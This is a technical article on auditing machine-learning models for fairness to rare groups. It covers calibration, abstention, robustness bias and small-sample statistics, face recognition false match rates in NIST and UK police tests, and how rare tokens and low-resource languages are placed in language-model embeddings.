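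These results matter most when someone uses the probability itself, for example to inform a patient or weigh a treatment's benefits against its risks, and less when a hospital only needs to rank patients or sets its threshold on held-out data. *Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance problem*, a case study, reports poor calibration after resampling but argues that the models can still be useful for separating low-risk from high-risk patients.

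If a developer has already balanced the data, the known sampling rate is the best starting point for correcting the scores. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* (Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a correction based on this rate and reports that it generally improved calibration without changing how well the models ranked patients. Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to a model's outputs, is a popular alternative, though *Using Platt's Scaling for Calibration After Undersampling* (2025) describes its limitations. The curve should take logits as input, because undersampling shifts the logits by a constant, and a logistic curve fitted to the probabilities cannot reproduce that shift.

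When recalibrating scores for a small group, the auditor should estimate as few parameters as possible. Isotonic calibration, which can fit any rising curve, tends to overfit small datasets (Kull, Silva Filho and Flach, 2017, *Beta calibration*). With 50 people, refitting only the intercept is usually safer.

### Letting the model decline uncertain cases

Developers sometimes have a classifier pass low-confidence cases to a person. This raises accuracy on the remaining cases if confident predictions are more often right, which may not be true for a rare group.

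The previous section's example with a 46-degree tilt, in which the head relied on the background about as much as on the bird, shows how abstention can fail. Suppose that the head now abstains on every bird whose score is within one standard deviation of the boundary:

| | Matching background | Mismatched background | All birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without abstention | 98.3% | 23% | 94.6% |
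| Accuracy on the remaining birds | 99.9% | 10% | 97.6% |
| Share of birds the head still classifies | 87% | 44% | 85% |

The head misclassifies most of the mismatched birds, including almost all of those farthest from the decision boundary. Abstaining on uncertain cases removes most of the mismatched birds it would have classified correctly. Even so, it makes fewer wrong decisions about mismatched birds in total, because it passes 56% of them to a person. Whether the group benefits depends on how accurately that person classifies them.

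Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that letting a model abstain when it was unsure lowered accuracy for the worst-off group in CelebA. In three other datasets (Waterbirds, chest X-rays and online comments), the worst-off group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. On MultiNLI, a language task about whether one sentence follows from another, every group improved, but unequally. When the model answered only the half of the cases it was most confident about, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-off group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, widening the gap between them from 12 points to 20.

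Jones and colleagues also compared each model with a hypothetical one that made the same numbers of correct and incorrect predictions but spread its abstentions across groups without favouring any. The worst-off groups did worse under the real models than under the hypothetical ones. The researchers' theory links this gap to the model's accuracy on a group before it abstains. If a group's scores follow a normal distribution, for example, abstention raises accuracy on that group when it starts above 50% and lowers it when it starts below.

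Jones and colleagues also tested models trained to do well on the worst-off group. These models had similar accuracy across groups before abstaining, and abstention improved accuracy for every group. Such training requires group labels for the training data. An auditor who has group labels only for the test data can still plot each group's accuracy, and the share of its cases the model classifies, at increasing confidence thresholds.

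### Groups closer to the boundary

Two groups can have the same accuracy even if one lies much closer to the boundary. Camera noise or a deliberate change to the image can more easily flip predictions for the closer group. Suppose one group's scores average 2 standard deviations from the boundary, on the correct side, and another's average 3. Their error rates are 2.3% and 0.1%, so both look accurate. A disturbance that moves every score half a standard deviation toward the boundary adds 4.4 percentage points to the first group's error rate but only 0.5 to the second's.

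Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) call such a difference robustness bias in *Fairness Through Robustness*. They measure the share of each group that the model classifies correctly and that lies more than a given distance from the boundary, then vary the distance. They define distance as how much the input image must change to cross the boundary, not as distance in the embedding.

Nobody can compute the exact distance from an image to a deep network's decision boundary. Nanda and colleagues estimated an upper bound with two attacks that search for a small change that flips the prediction. They estimated a lower bound with randomized smoothing, which averages predictions over noisy copies of an image and calculates how much the image can change without changing the averaged prediction. They then compared these estimates with exact distances in a linear model, for 151 classes and demographic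 groups in five datasets. Each attack matched the exact calculation on whether a group was closer to the boundary than everyone else in 125 of the 151 cases, and smoothing matched it in 101.

In all the networks tested for predicting age from face photographs, people labelled Black tended to be closer to the decision boundary than others, and people labelled Asian farther away. Some other groups' positions varied between networks. These comparisons used the datasets' existing groups, so they don't show whether rarity caused the differences.

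Equalising accuracy across groups can make a model less robust. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) found that pushing harder for equal group accuracy during training narrowed the accuracy gaps but moved test images closer to the decision boundary on average. An auditor should therefore repeat the distance test after any correction.

### What a small test sample can show

All these tests are less informative for a small group. If a model makes $e$ errors on $n$ people, the Wilson interval contains every true error rate $p$ that satisfies

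$$\left|\frac{e}{n} - p\right| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This gives the following 95% intervals:

| Errors | People tested | 95% interval for the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0% to 7.1% |
| 5 | 50 | 4.3% to 21.4% |
| 50 | 500 | 7.7% to 12.9% |
| 500 | 5,000 | 9.2% to 10.9% |

Suppose the common group has an error rate of 5%, and the model makes five errors among 50 members of the rare group. The rare group's measured rate is 10%, but the confidence interval includes both 5% and 20%, so the auditor cannot conclude either that the model serves the rare group worse or that it serves both groups equally well. A true rate of 30% is unlikely, however. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 10% and 5%, the auditor needs about 185 members of the rare group, even if the common group's rate is known exactly.

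The share of sick patients that a model detects is calculated from the sick patients alone. *Explainable machine learning for predicting in-hospital mortality in acute heart failure* (2026) had 13 deaths in its test set. A random forest identified 11 of them, boosted trees 10 and an established clinical score 12. The 95% interval for the random forest runs from 58% to 96%, which is too wide to rank the three methods.

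Calibration is no easier to measure. In a group of 50 with an average risk near 20%, the standard error of the calibration intercept is at least 0.35. The 95% interval then extends about 0.7 in each direction, so the test can miss an error that doubles or halves the odds. With 5,000 people, the interval extends only about 0.07 in each direction.

Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If an auditor checks 20 groups that the model serves equally well, about one will appear different at the 95% level by chance. The auditor therefore needs to confirm any apparent difference on new data.

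The most direct remedy is to label more members of the rare group for testing, chosen at random from within the group. Adding only sick members would narrow the interval for the detection rate, but it would also raise the group's apparent risk and make a calibrated model appear to underestimate risk.

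## Auditing face recognition systems

A face matcher has no linear head to inspect, so auditors use similarity scores for pairs of photographs of the same person and pairs of photographs of different people. If pairs of different people tend to score higher in one group than in another, a shared threshold will falsely match more of those pairs in the first group.

### One threshold, different false match rates

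Suppose that strangers' scores follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation in groups A and B, but average higher in B. If the threshold lies $z$ standard deviations above A's average, and B's average is $\delta$ standard deviations above A's, the false match rates are

$$\text{FMR}_A = \Phi(-z), \qquad \text{FMR}_B = \Phi(-z + \delta)$$

| Group A's false match rate | Group B's rate if $\delta$ = 0.5 | Group B's rate if $\delta$ = 1 |
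|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.8 times as high | 18 times as high |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8.3 times as high | 55 times as high |

Small shifts in the distribution of similarity scores between different people matter because false matches come from its extreme tail. A stricter threshold lowers the false match rates of both groups being compared but increases the ratio between them, so the ratio is hard to interpret unless the auditor also reports the threshold.

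In *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race*, Krishnapriya, Vangara and colleagues (2019) tested two commercial and two open face matchers on MORPH, a collection of police mugshots, using 42,620 photographs of African-American people and 10,611 of white people. All four matchers gave higher similarity scores to African-American pairs than to white pairs, both when the two photographs showed different people and when they showed the same person. At a given threshold, African-American faces therefore generally had more false matches and fewer missed matches.

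For one of the open matchers, a ResNet, the average scores for different-person and same-person pairs were 6.69 standard deviations apart for African-American faces and 6.59 for white faces. The embedding separated people about equally well in both groups, but the two groups needed different thresholds.

### How separate thresholds hide the gap

Suppose that in group A, similarity scores average 0 for images of different people and 6 for images of the same person, and that both averages are one point higher in group B. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 3 for A and 4 for B, accuracy is 99.87% in both groups. With a threshold of 3 for both, the false match rate is 0.13% in A and 2.3% in B. If an auditor reports only the accuracy with separate thresholds, the system will appear to treat the groups equally.

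ROC curves have the same weakness because they plot the share of same-person pairs that a matcher accepts against its false match rate, without showing the threshold. In the MORPH study, the curves were better for white faces with two matchers and for African-American faces with the other two, even though all four matchers had a higher false match rate for African-American faces at any fixed threshold.

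Many papers report accuracy on Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), a benchmark with 6,000 pairs of photographs for each of four groups, labelled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. Researchers usually choose the best threshold for each group separately. Bultygov and colleagues show that this can hide a gap in false match rates when all groups share one threshold. Their strongest model was more accurate on Asian faces (99.4%) than on white ones (98.9%), but at the threshold that gave a false match rate of 0.1% for pairs of different white people, the rate for pairs of different Asian people was 0.48%.

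Ranking models by how much this kind of accuracy varies between groups can reverse the order given by their false match rates. One model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.53 points across groups, compared with 0.67 for another, but the first model had higher false match rates for all three non-white groups at the shared threshold.

Like Labeled Faces in the Wild, RFW has too few standard pairs for this test, since a false match rate of 0.1% produces only about three errors per group. Bultygov and colleagues instead compared every photograph with every other one in its group, which gave about 50 million pairs of different people per group. These pairs are not independent, because one face that resembles many others can produce many false matches. An auditor should therefore compute confidence intervals by resampling people rather than pairs.

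Accuracy can understate a gap between groups. In *Towards Fair Face Verification*, Sarridis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2023) measured accuracies of 95.9% for white faces and 92.4% for African faces, a difference of 3.5 points. When they fixed the false match rate at 1%, the matcher recognised 91.4% of same-person pairs for white faces and 80.1% for African faces, a difference of 11.3 points.

### The US government's tests

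The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the largest test of this kind in 2019. It covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers and used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people from government databases. When the algorithms compared two photographs, Asian and African-American faces had higher false match rates than white faces, often by a factor of 10 to 100. Under the normal model above, if the rate for white faces is 1 in 100,000, a shift of about 0.55 standard deviations would produce a rate 10 times higher, and a shift of about 1.2 would produce a rate 100 times higher.

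Among algorithms developed in the United States, American Indian faces had the highest false match rates. Some algorithms developed in Asian countries showed no such large difference between Asian and white faces. In searches of 1.6 million FBI mugshots, false positives were more common for African-American women, though not with every algorithm. The algorithms with the smallest differences were also among the most accurate, so reducing the gap doesn't necessarily require giving up accuracy.

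NIST continues this work in *FRTE Demographics* (Face Recognition Technology Evaluation), a public table last updated in March 2025. For each algorithm, NIST fixes one threshold that gives an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000, then compares high-quality portraits of strangers who share a sex, age group and region of birth. This is a demanding test, since Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2020) found in *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* that five commercial algorithms all gave higher similarity scores to strangers of the same sex and race than to other strangers.

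The table lists the ratio of the worst group's false match rate to the best group's, along with measures that use all the groups, such as the worst rate divided by the geometric mean. The worst-to-best ratio is easy to understand but depends heavily on the best group's rate, which is hard to measure. If that rate is 3 in a million, it takes about 33 million comparisons to expect 100 false matches.

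Missed matches depend much more on image quality than false matches do, so NIST reports them separately, using airport entry photographs. The rate rises when photographs of dark-skinned people are underexposed, when those of fair-skinned people are overexposed, and when nobody adjusts the camera for very tall or short travellers.

### The UK police database

Police in the United Kingdom search a national database of more than 19 million custody photographs for matches to images of unknown people, for example from security cameras. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the software the police use, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people and of men and women.

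With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The laboratory also ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database, where any result above the threshold was a false positive. The results depended on the threshold:

| Group | Searches with a false positive, threshold 0.8 | Correct matches found, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 91% |
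| Asian | 4.0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 87% |

At a match threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. It was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41. At 0.9, there were no false positives in any group, but the software missed 8% of the correct matches overall, and more among Black people than among white or Asian people.

The higher miss rate for Black people seems to contradict the MORPH study, in which African-American faces had fewer missed matches. Image quality may explain the difference. MORPH compares mugshots with mugshots, while the laboratory also used selfies and phone pictures in uncontrolled light. According to *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), a review of work at two US universities, NIST's 2019 report found more missed matches for white people in mugshots and for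 African-American people in lower-quality images.

The exact ratios are uncertain. If each volunteer contributed about equally, white people accounted for roughly 1,640 of the 3,914 searches, so their 0.04% false positive rate represents at most about one false positive. The true rate for white people could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, which would make the rate for Black people 16 times as high as theirs instead of 140 times. The 60 Black women account for about 590 searches and 58 false positives. Since different photographs of one woman are likely to match the same stranger, those 58 might come from as few as six women. Even so, 58 is far more than the roughly two false positives for Black men.

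These rates also don't carry over directly to the real database. If a search compares the image with each of $N$ photographs independently, the chance of at least one false match is

$$1 - (1 - \text{FMR})^N$$

If the false match rate is one in a million, the chance that a search returns at least one false match is 3% in a database of 30,000 photographs and 26% in one of 300,000. Most false matches involve people of the same sex and race, so the chance depends mainly on how many photographs are of people in the searched person's group. The people at risk are those whose photographs are in the database, since a false match can make one of them a suspect.

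Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (December 2025) that police chiefs had learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold for possible matches, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%.

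Those percentages don't show how many of the lost leads were correct. In the laboratory's test, a threshold of 0.9 kept 92% of correct matches, which suggests that many of the lost leads were false. But security camera images are often much less clear than the volunteers' photographs, so the higher threshold may also have removed many correct matches. To find out, the police would need to record how often leads at each score are correct, separately for each group.

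The Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to say which threshold the police were using. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias earlier, and it asked the Home Office for urgent clarification. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though nobody knows how many people the police questioned after a false match. Police make about 25,000 such searches a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*. They were using an old version of the software, which Cognitec had released in 2020 and updated several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

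The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes the same kind of test, in which the algorithm made no errors at any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981 on its own scale. At a much lower threshold, where 5% of searches produced a false positive, only the differences between age groups were statistically significant. At a much higher threshold, the algorithm found 95.3% of the correct matches for Black men but 90.2% for Black women.

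This is a large improvement, but even with no false positives in about 590 searches for Black women, the 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate extends to 0.65%. The interval would be wider if it accounted for repeated photographs of the same woman. The real searches will also use a far larger database and poorer images.

As of December 2025, the Home Office planned to test the algorithm in operation early in 2026 and expected it to enter service that year. In its *Summary* (2025), the Home Office promises to monitor the system's fairness in use but lets the police decide on later changes to the settings as a matter of operational policy. A future audit will therefore need to check the threshold in use as well as the algorithm.

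### Crowded, not sparse

Bultygov and colleagues found that the density of different people's faces in the embedding was higher among non-white people than among white people, and higher among women than among men, which explains why strangers within these groups get higher match scores. The density of each person's own images hardly differed between racial groups. These findings contradict Brown and Russell, who attributed unequal errors in face matching to underrepresented groups lying in low-density regions of the embedding.

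Other measurements show the same pattern. Sarridis and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity within each group and found 0.002 for white faces, 0.009 for Asian, 0.020 for African and 0.032 for Indian ones. Gwilliam and colleagues found that white faces were the most spread out in their models.

The false match rate depends on the spread of similarity scores as well as their average. In the study by Sarridis and colleagues, Indian faces had the highest average similarity, but African faces had the lowest accuracy. One possible reason is that scores within the African group varied about 15% more than those within the white group. At a threshold that gives white strangers a false match rate of 0.1%, this extra variation alone would raise the rate to about 0.36% if the scores were normally distributed. An auditor should compare the upper tails of the distributions as well as their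 averages.

**Matching by density.** Bultygov and colleagues use these differences in a correction called DenseFace, which leaves the network unchanged. For each photograph, the method finds the 128 nearest people in a balanced reference set and estimates their concentration $\kappa$, using the margin of 60 degrees described earlier. It then treats the photograph's embedding as the centre of a von Mises–Fisher distribution with that concentration. The score for a pair measures how much their two distributions overlap:

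$$S_{ij} = \ln C(\kappa_i) + \ln C(\kappa_j) - \ln C\bigl(\|\kappa_i u_i + \kappa_j u_j\|\bigr)$$

Here $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the embeddings scaled to length 1, and $C(\kappa)$ is the constant that makes the distribution's total probability 1. In a crowded region $\kappa$ is large and the distributions are narrow, so two faces must be more similar to get the same score.

In a 512-dimensional embedding, for example, $\kappa$ is about 3,600 if a face's neighbours are at right angles to one another, and about 4,400 if their average cosine similarity is 0.05. Two faces in the second, denser region need a cosine similarity of 0.41 to get the same score as two faces in the sparser region with a similarity of 0.30.

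The method doesn't need to know anyone's race when it compares two photographs, because a face's neighbours reflect the density of its own region. It greatly reduced the differences on RFW. The table shows false matches per 1,000 pairs of strangers, at a threshold that gives one per 1,000 for white faces:

| Group | Model 1, cosine similarity | Model 1, DenseFace | Model 2, cosine similarity | Model 2, DenseFace |
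|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 8.8 | 0.9 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Asian | 7.7 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Indian | 6.0 | 0.6 | 5.4 | 1.4 |

Model 1 is a ResNet-50 and Model 2 is a ResNet-100, each trained on a different large, unbalanced dataset. A small network that predicts the density directly did slightly better on Model 2 and added less than 2% to the processing time.

The correction can also go too far, as it did for Asian faces in Model 1. Its effect depends heavily on the number of neighbours. Model 1's rate for African faces fell to 0.03 per 1,000 with 10 neighbours, but was 4.9 with 1,024. Bultygov and colleagues compared these settings on RFW itself, so anyone using the method needs to choose the number on separate data.

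DenseFace reportedly recognises as many same-person pairs as cosine similarity does, but the results by race use a separate threshold for each group. At a shared threshold, a method that lowers scores in crowded regions of the embedding space could miss more matches there, and an audit would have to measure this directly.

### Testing the training-data explanation

Training on equal numbers from each group does not eliminate crowding, so a shortage of training examples cannot be the only cause. Sarridis and colleagues found the differences they reported in a network trained on 28,000 celebrities, with roughly equal numbers in four ranges of skin tone. Bultygov and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on a racially balanced dataset and set the threshold to give one false match per 1,000 pairs of white strangers. At that threshold, the network produced 6.2 false matches per 1,000 pairs for African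 faces, 4.0 for Indian faces and 1.7 for Asian faces. The rate for Asian faces was much lower than Model 1's, but the rate for African faces was only modestly lower, and the two training sets also differed in size and content.

Gwilliam and colleagues varied the mix systematically. They trained networks on 89 combinations of the four racial groups, always using 5,000 people with 18 photographs each, and measured accuracy on RFW. Some unequal mixes gave more even results than the balanced one:

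| Training mix | African | Asian | White | Indian | Average | Variance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of each group | 71.7% | 71.7% | 80.7% | 75.3% | 74.8% | 13.5 |
| 40% African, 20% each other group | 74.5% | 71.9% | 80.3% | 75.6% | 75.6% | 9.4 |
| 25% African, 75% Asian | 71.5% | 70.2% | 72.1% | 70.4% | 71.0% | 0.6 |

The mix in the last row gave the most even accuracies across groups, but it lowered accuracy for every group, most of all for white faces. The mix with 40% African faces is more useful because it raised the average while narrowing the differences. Still, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.6 points, and the most even of 89 results would probably be less even on new data. The results are also accuracies rather than false match rates at a shared threshold.

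Training data still mattered in the experiment. When the training set contained no African faces, accuracy on them was between 55% and 67%, where guessing gives 50%. But training on a group's own faces was not always best for that group. In a related experiment, networks trained only on white faces were 76.4% accurate on Asian faces, compared with 71.8% for networks trained only on Asian faces. One possible reason is that faces filled more of the frame in the Asian training photographs than in the test photographs. Adding photographs of people already in the training set usually helped more than adding the same number of photographs of new people, so the number of people alone is not an adequate measure of a group's representation.

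Sex shows a similar pattern. In *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations*, training on only women instead of only men raised accuracy on white women from 94.9% to 97.7%, at a false match rate of 0.001%. When the training set had equal numbers of men and women, accuracy was 97.5% for white women and 99.2% for white men.

Comparing algorithms on the same faces provides the best evidence that training data or other choices by developers matter. Krishnapriya and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which a combination of Western algorithms recognised white faces better and a combination of East Asian algorithms recognised East Asian faces better. If East Asian faces were simply harder to tell apart, both combinations should have done worse on them. NIST's results for algorithms from Asian countries support the same conclusion, but neither study separates the effect of training data from the effects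 of developers' other choices.

### Rival explanations

Most other proposed causes explain missed matches better than false matches. In MORPH, a commercial quality checker passed 57% of the photographs of white people but only 48% of those of African-American people, mainly because of differences in brightness. When Krishnapriya and colleagues kept only the photographs that passed, fewer same-person pairs had very low similarity scores. The difference in quality did not account for the higher scores between photographs of different African-American people.

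Hair has a similarly limited effect on the accuracy gap between women and men. Women's hair often covers their ears and the sides of their faces. In the MORPH photographs that *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations* describes, the face filled 25% to 45% of most women's pictures and 45% to 70% of most men's. Researchers masked the outer parts of the pictures and matched men and women by the visible area of the face. Missed matches then became as rare among African-American and white women as among men, or slightly rarer, but women still had more false matches.

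To test skin tone separately from race, researchers compared two sets of photographs of African-American men. One set came from pairs of strangers whose similarity scores were high enough to cause false matches, and the other came from pairs of strangers with typical scores. Darker skin was about equally common in both sets, so skin tone alone probably didn't cause the false matches. Matching men's and women's photographs for variation in face height, or for the ratio of face width to height, also made no visible difference.

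| Proposed cause | Effect on missed matches | Effect on false matches |
|---|---|---|
| Poor lighting or exposure | Raises them | Does not explain the racial gap in MORPH |
| Hair covering the face | Explains the excess among African-American and white women | Women's excess remains |
| Darker skin | Can raise them in underexposed photographs | No clear effect among African-American men |
| Face height and proportions | No visible effect on the gap between men and women | No visible effect on the gap between men and women |
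| More similar faces | Not a likely cause | Fits the evidence, but hard to separate from training |

Similarity between faces is the hardest explanation to test. The review concludes that women's faces are inherently more similar, because women's embeddings merged into clusters at smaller distances than men's. But the embeddings came from a network trained on fewer women than men. Such a network may place women's faces close together because they look alike, or because it never learned the features that distinguish them. Measuring similarity without the network, for example from three-dimensional scans, would help separate the two explanations.

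Outsiders can rarely test the training-data explanation on commercial products, which Howard and colleagues describe as black boxes that can be evaluated only through their similarity scores. In their study, patterns related to race and sex accounted on average for about 10% of the variation in five face algorithms' scores, but for less than 2% in an iris recognition algorithm tested on the same people. When they mathematically removed those patterns, the scores for strangers of the same race and sex fell, but the gap between scores for strangers and scores for same-person pairs also narrowed. An auditor can obtain this kind of evidence without the vendor's help, but needs details of the training data, or a version of the algorithm retrained on a different mix of data, to find out whether underrepresentation caused the patterns.

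## Auditing language models and text classifiers

Many language models are open, so an auditor can inspect their embeddings at every layer, whereas commercial face matchers provide little beyond similarity scores. The group underrepresented in the training data may be a word, a name, a dialect or a whole language.

### How a rare word gets its embedding

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's input embedding in a table. Later layers turn the context into a vector $h$, and a linear head with one weight vector per token scores every candidate for the next token. (BERT, an older model, instead predicts hidden tokens from the words on both sides.) Each token is therefore a class, and nearly all classes are rare. *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2019) reports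 that even "is" makes up only about 1% of a standard English–German translation dataset.

An input embedding gets a useful update only when its token appears in the training text. *Multilingual Pixel Representations for Translation and Effective Cross-lingual Transfer* (Salesky, Verma et al., 2023) reports that an average batch updated about 3% of the embedding table in a translation model for 59 languages. The weight vectors in the output head, however, change at every step. Training pulls a rare token's output vector toward the token's own contexts a few times and pushes it away from nearly all others, as it does with a rare class in supervised training.

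Many language models use weight tying, meaning that one table serves as both the input embeddings and the output head. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) found that the output head supplied about 70% of the shared table's learning signal early in training. In such a model, updates from the output head largely determine even a rare word's input embedding. Larger recent models, including Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, usually keep separate tables, and an auditor should measure both.

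Gao and colleagues analyzed how training moves the weight vector of a token that never appears in the data. If all the context vectors lie on one side of the origin, some direction has a negative dot product with all of them, and moving the token's weight vector in that direction always lowers the loss. The vectors of all unseen tokens therefore move the same way, like those of the empty classes in the CIFAR-100 experiment, and rare tokens should end up close together for much the same reason.

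This account is incomplete because, in each training example, the pushes on all the other tokens add up to exactly the strength of the pull on the correct one. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) point out in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* that plain gradient descent therefore leaves the average weight vector where it started. They attribute the shared drift to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which divides each update by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. That average is roughly proportional to a token's frequency, so a token 10,000 times rarer moves about 100 times as far for the same gradient, and the pushes and pulls no longer cancel.

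When they gave all tokens the same divisor, the drift almost disappeared. They measured isotropy, which is how evenly the vectors point in all directions:

$$\text{isotropy} = \frac{\min_a Z(a)}{\max_a Z(a)}, \qquad Z(a) = \sum_k e^{a \cdot w_k}$$

where $a$ runs over the table's main directions and 1 means perfectly even. In their 760-million-parameter model with the most training data, isotropy rose from 0.28 to 0.94, but the test loss fell only from 2.68 to 2.65. A small gain is what one would expect, because a shift shared by every weight vector doesn't affect predictions.

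Adam can also cause a model to assign too little probability to rare tokens. If the model's head has an intercept, the average predicted probability of each token should settle at the token's frequency. In a small model trained with a running average of about 20 steps, a common setting for large models, rare tokens typically got only 7% of the probability they should have had, according to *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026). Lengthening the average to about 1,000 steps raised this to 94%.

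### Stopping the pushes

Yu, Song and colleagues (2021) tested the role of the pushes directly in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*. They trained a six-layer model on Wikipedia articles, classed the rarest 20% of its tokens as rare, and switched off part of the training signal for these tokens in some runs. The table gives perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 800 corresponds to guessing among 800 equally likely tokens.

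| Training of the rare embeddings | Perplexity, frequent tokens | Perplexity, rare tokens | Isotropy of the whole table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 16.6 | 814 | 0.29 |
| None (left at their random starting values) | 16.5 | 3,018 | 0.74 |
| No pushes from contexts of other rare tokens | 16.6 | 645 | 0.32 |

"Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens" shows that leaving rare tokens' embeddings untrained also made frequent tokens' embeddings more evenly spread. The harm came from training updates that push rare embeddings away from contexts where a non-rare token comes next. Without those updates, perplexity on rare tokens was almost ten times lower than in the last row of the table, though results for medium-frequency tokens were slightly worse.

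Yu and colleagues then weakened the pushes more for rarer tokens, so that a token appearing once every 100 steps received 1% of the usual push. In a larger model, perplexity on rare tokens fell from 439 to 75, and the number of different rare tokens it predicted rose from 91 to 345, compared with 300 in the human text. Overall perplexity stayed at 15.51. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that rare tokens make up only about 0.2% of the text, so a model's predictions of them can change a lot with little effect on overall perplexity.

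The probabilities for rare tokens improved more than their embeddings did. Across four tests of whether similar words have similar embeddings, the gain was smallest on the rare-word test, where the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.32 to 0.36.

### Sparse or clustered?

Gao and colleagues found the word embeddings of a translation model huddled in a narrow cone, with positive cosine similarities between almost all pairs. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, reported that rare words "disperse sparsely" in BERT. They wanted to explain why BERT's sentence embeddings, which average the outputs of its last layers, match human judgements of similarity so poorly. But what they measured was the word table, using Euclidean distance. The last column here divides their distances by the vectors' lengths:

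| Frequency rank of the words | Mean length | Mean distance to 3 nearest words | Distance divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| 100 to 500 | 1.04 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| 500 to 5,000 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 0.95 |
| Above 5,000 | 1.45 | 1.30 | 0.90 |

The embeddings of the rarest words are 69% farther from their neighbours than those of the most common words, mostly because their vectors are longer. Relative to vector length, they are only 11% farther.

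Two words can be far apart by Euclidean distance and close by cosine similarity, or the reverse. Vectors of length 10 that are 10 degrees apart have a distance of 1.74 and a cosine similarity of 0.98, while vectors of length 1 that are 60 degrees apart have a distance of 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.5.

Rare words have longer vectors in some models but not in others. Lopardo and colleagues examined a one-billion-parameter model early in training and found that the head's weight vectors were mostly longer for more frequent words, up to about 10,000 occurrences. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk shifted the correlation between length and frequency from −0.64 to 0.81 in the model described above by changing the optimiser.

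BERT's contextual embeddings show a different pattern again. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found that cosine similarity understates how similar people consider two uses of a frequent word. Frequent words therefore appear more scattered in context, although they are densely packed in the table. An auditor who reports that a rare word is "sparse" needs to name the layer and the measure.

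A rare word's neighbours may have little to do with its meaning, whichever measure one uses. *FRAGE* (2018) found that the nearest neighbours of sampled rare words were mostly other rare words.

### Low-resource languages

The largest comparison across languages is *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (Meyer and Buys, 2026). Meyer and Buys ran sentences in 30 languages through nine open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The models' training data is undisclosed, so they used the amount of text for each language in a public web collection as a proxy. This ranged from over 200 billion characters for English to under 100 million for Wolof.

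At each layer, they computed the average cosine similarity of 1,000 random pairs of tokens, and IsoScore, which measures how evenly the variance of the embeddings is spread over the dimensions. Unlike cosine similarity, IsoScore ignores a shift shared by all the vectors. These are the rank correlations with data size in the final layer, from the smallest to the largest model of each family:

| Models | Data size and cosine similarity | Data size and IsoScore |
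|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 (1B, 3B, 8B) | −0.88, −0.90, −0.95 | 0.85, 0.88, 0.85 |
| Qwen3 (1.7B, 4B, 8B) | −0.73, −0.74, −0.58 | 0.48, 0.73, 0.70 |
| Gemma 3 (1B, 4B, 12B) | −0.42, −0.40, −0.25 | 0.53, 0.47, 0.25 |

Languages with less data were more crowded in every model. Model family mattered more than model size, and the link between data and crowding was weakest in Gemma, the family that handles many languages best. With 30 languages, a correlation below about 0.36 could easily be due to chance, so the largest Gemma model shows no clear effect on its own.

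The results were less consistent in earlier layers. Halfway through the network, languages with more data tended to have lower cosine similarity in Llama and Qwen, with correlations of −0.85 to −0.93. A quarter of the way through Gemma's 4-billion-parameter model, they tended to have higher similarity, with a correlation of 0.80. IsoScore showed no consistent pattern before the final layer.

Differences between language families could contribute alongside scarce data, since all the languages in the two upper tiers are European languages or Turkish, while all those in the three lower tiers are spoken in Africa. Amharic, the only one of the 30 not in Latin script, was an outlier in every analysis, but the main pattern held among the Latin-script languages alone.

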